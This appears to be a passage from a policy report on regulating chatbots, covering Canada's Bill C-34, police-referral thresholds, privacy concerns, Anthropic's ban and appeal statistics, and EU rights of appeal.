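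Canada may soon regulate chatbots directly through Bill C-34, which was introduced on June 10, 2026, and hadn't passed second reading in the House of Commons when Western Standard's *Marc Miller says online safety bill raises ‘fine line’ over legitimate discussion* reported on it in September. The bill would require AI companies to reduce the risk of harmful output and have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). Bruno says these protocols would interrupt the conversation and direct the user to human help. That would help people in distress who are willing to accept it, but it wouldn't require companies to warn the police about people who aren't willing.

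The bill would cover a chatbot only if people can use it to simulate a lasting, human-like relationship. Osler, a Canadian law firm, concludes in *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* that ChatGPT and Claude meet the other four parts of the definition and that this one is the least certain. This requirement depends on what a system can do, so a general assistant could qualify even if its maker never intended it as a companion.

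Osler compares the definition with those in recent laws in California and Washington. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. Like the Canadian bill as Bruno describes it, the law requires operators to refer users to help, and it doesn't require them to report threats against other people.

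### Privacy, speech and mistaken reports

Bruno argues that requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. A hypothetical example supports the second concern. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10 of whom will write about an attack and then carry it out within a year. If the service reports eight of them and wrongly reports one in 100,000 of the other users, the police receive about 1,008 reports, fewer than 1% of which concern a future attacker. With stricter criteria, it might report three attackers and wrongly report one in a million other users. The police would then receive about 103 reports, about 3% of them correct.

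Low precision doesn't prove that the looser criteria are worse. They would identify five more attackers but would also produce 900 more mistaken reports. Many people would accept that if a mistaken report led only to a short conversation with an officer, but the consequences can be much more serious. In February, OpenAI defended its threshold by saying that an unannounced police visit can be distressing, especially for a young person and their family. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how the police respond, which the operator doesn't control. A mistaken report probably does less damage if it reaches someone trained in threat assessment than if it sends armed officers to a house.

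A second worry is that people will stop saying things they have every right to say. Users write violent fiction, ask about massacres in the news and describe anger they would never act on. If they believe a stranger may read these conversations and call the police, some will keep quiet. That would be especially harmful for people in distress, because a chatbot can't direct them to help if they never mention the problem. Operators would struggle to measure how often this happens because they have no record of conversations people decided not to have.

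OpenAI replies that its reviewers have limited access to user data, work in secure systems and are bound by confidentiality rules. They also read the surrounding conversation, because an automated flag may not capture what the user intended. Cases that suggest serious harm then go to a smaller, more detailed investigation that uses structured criteria. With these measures, fewer people read a conversation and fewer weak cases reach the police. But they don't help a user who objects to anyone reading it, and reviewers who read more context to avoid a mistake also see more of the user's private life.

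OpenAI can sometimes contact someone other than the police. When its systems and reviewers find possible signs of acute distress in a teenager's conversations, it may notify a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's, sharing only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe. In April 2026, it was also preparing a feature to let adults name a trusted contact. A friend can often do more than a police officer for someone who is suicidal, but contacting a relative makes much less sense when that relative may be the intended victim.

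Another objection is that companies set the threshold themselves. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is uncomfortable that companies make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight, as quoted in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). Bruno similarly argues that if nobody outside a company can examine its threshold for police referrals, the public can't tell whether the system works. OpenAI has published the general wording of its criterion, but "credible" leaves so much to judgment that two companies could use the same words and refer very different numbers of people to police.

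Publishing the detailed criteria would help people who want to stay just below them. An operator could instead publish how many accounts it banned for violence, how many of those it referred to the police, and how often the police found the information useful. A regulator could examine individual cases in confidence. Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission to oversee companies' safety plans, and Bruno wants the commission to have the power and expertise to inspect the evidence behind those plans.

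### How users can appeal

A user who disagrees with a single block usually has little reason to appeal, because rewording the question is faster than waiting for a decision. A banned user does need to appeal, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let users ask for a review of a ban.

Anthropic publishes the number of bans, appeals and reversals every six months. The table draws on the two editions of its Transparency Hub mentioned above and those of February 2025 and July 2026. The percentages were calculated from the published figures.

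| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

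In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and overturned about 25 times as many bans. Overturned bans may have grown faster than bans because rapid expansion made enforcement less accurate, because reviewers became more willing to correct mistakes, or because one faulty rule caused many of the wrongful bans. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

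The number of wrongful bans is also uncertain, because the holders of more than 96% of the accounts banned in that period did not appeal. If they had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans instead of 42,000. The true figure is probably well below 1.2 million, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. It could still be far above 42,000, because some harmless users don't appeal and reviewers presumably reject some appeals that should succeed.

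These figures are also weak evidence of how accurately guards detect harmful requests, because they include bans for any breach of Anthropic's terms, such as using Claude from a country where the company doesn't offer it. Many of the accounts may belong to resellers who open thousands at a time and never appeal. Separate figures for each reason for a ban, with the share of bans that a person had reviewed beforehand, would be much more informative. For example, a high reversal rate for automatic bans and a low one for reviewed bans would be good evidence that review before a ban is worthwhile.

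EU law gives users of some services stronger rights. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, online platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision such as a suspension. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, so a platform can't leave it entirely to software. The General Data Protection Regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Losing a chatbot account might not meet that standard for a casual user, but it could for someone whose work depends on the account.

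Article 21 of the Digital Services Act also lets platform users take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, accepts complaints about suspended accounts, but the platforms listed in its *Transparency Report* (2026) are social networks such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. A person banned from a chatbot would have to find another body or rely on the company's own appeal process.

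An appeal can correct mistakes only if the user knows roughly what the accusation is. A novelist with 200 conversations would struggle to answer "You violated our policy on violence", but could reply usefully if told the date of the conversation and the rule involved. More detail also helps people who are testing the filter, so the operator may have to give less in the most dangerous categories. A second reviewer should decide the appeal, because people tend to defend judgments they have already made. That reviewer should not see the first one's conclusion.

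Restoring a user's account on appeal doesn't withdraw a report the operator has already made to the police. If the operator later concludes that the report was mistaken, it should at least send the police a correction, since the original may otherwise stay on file long after the user has regained the account.
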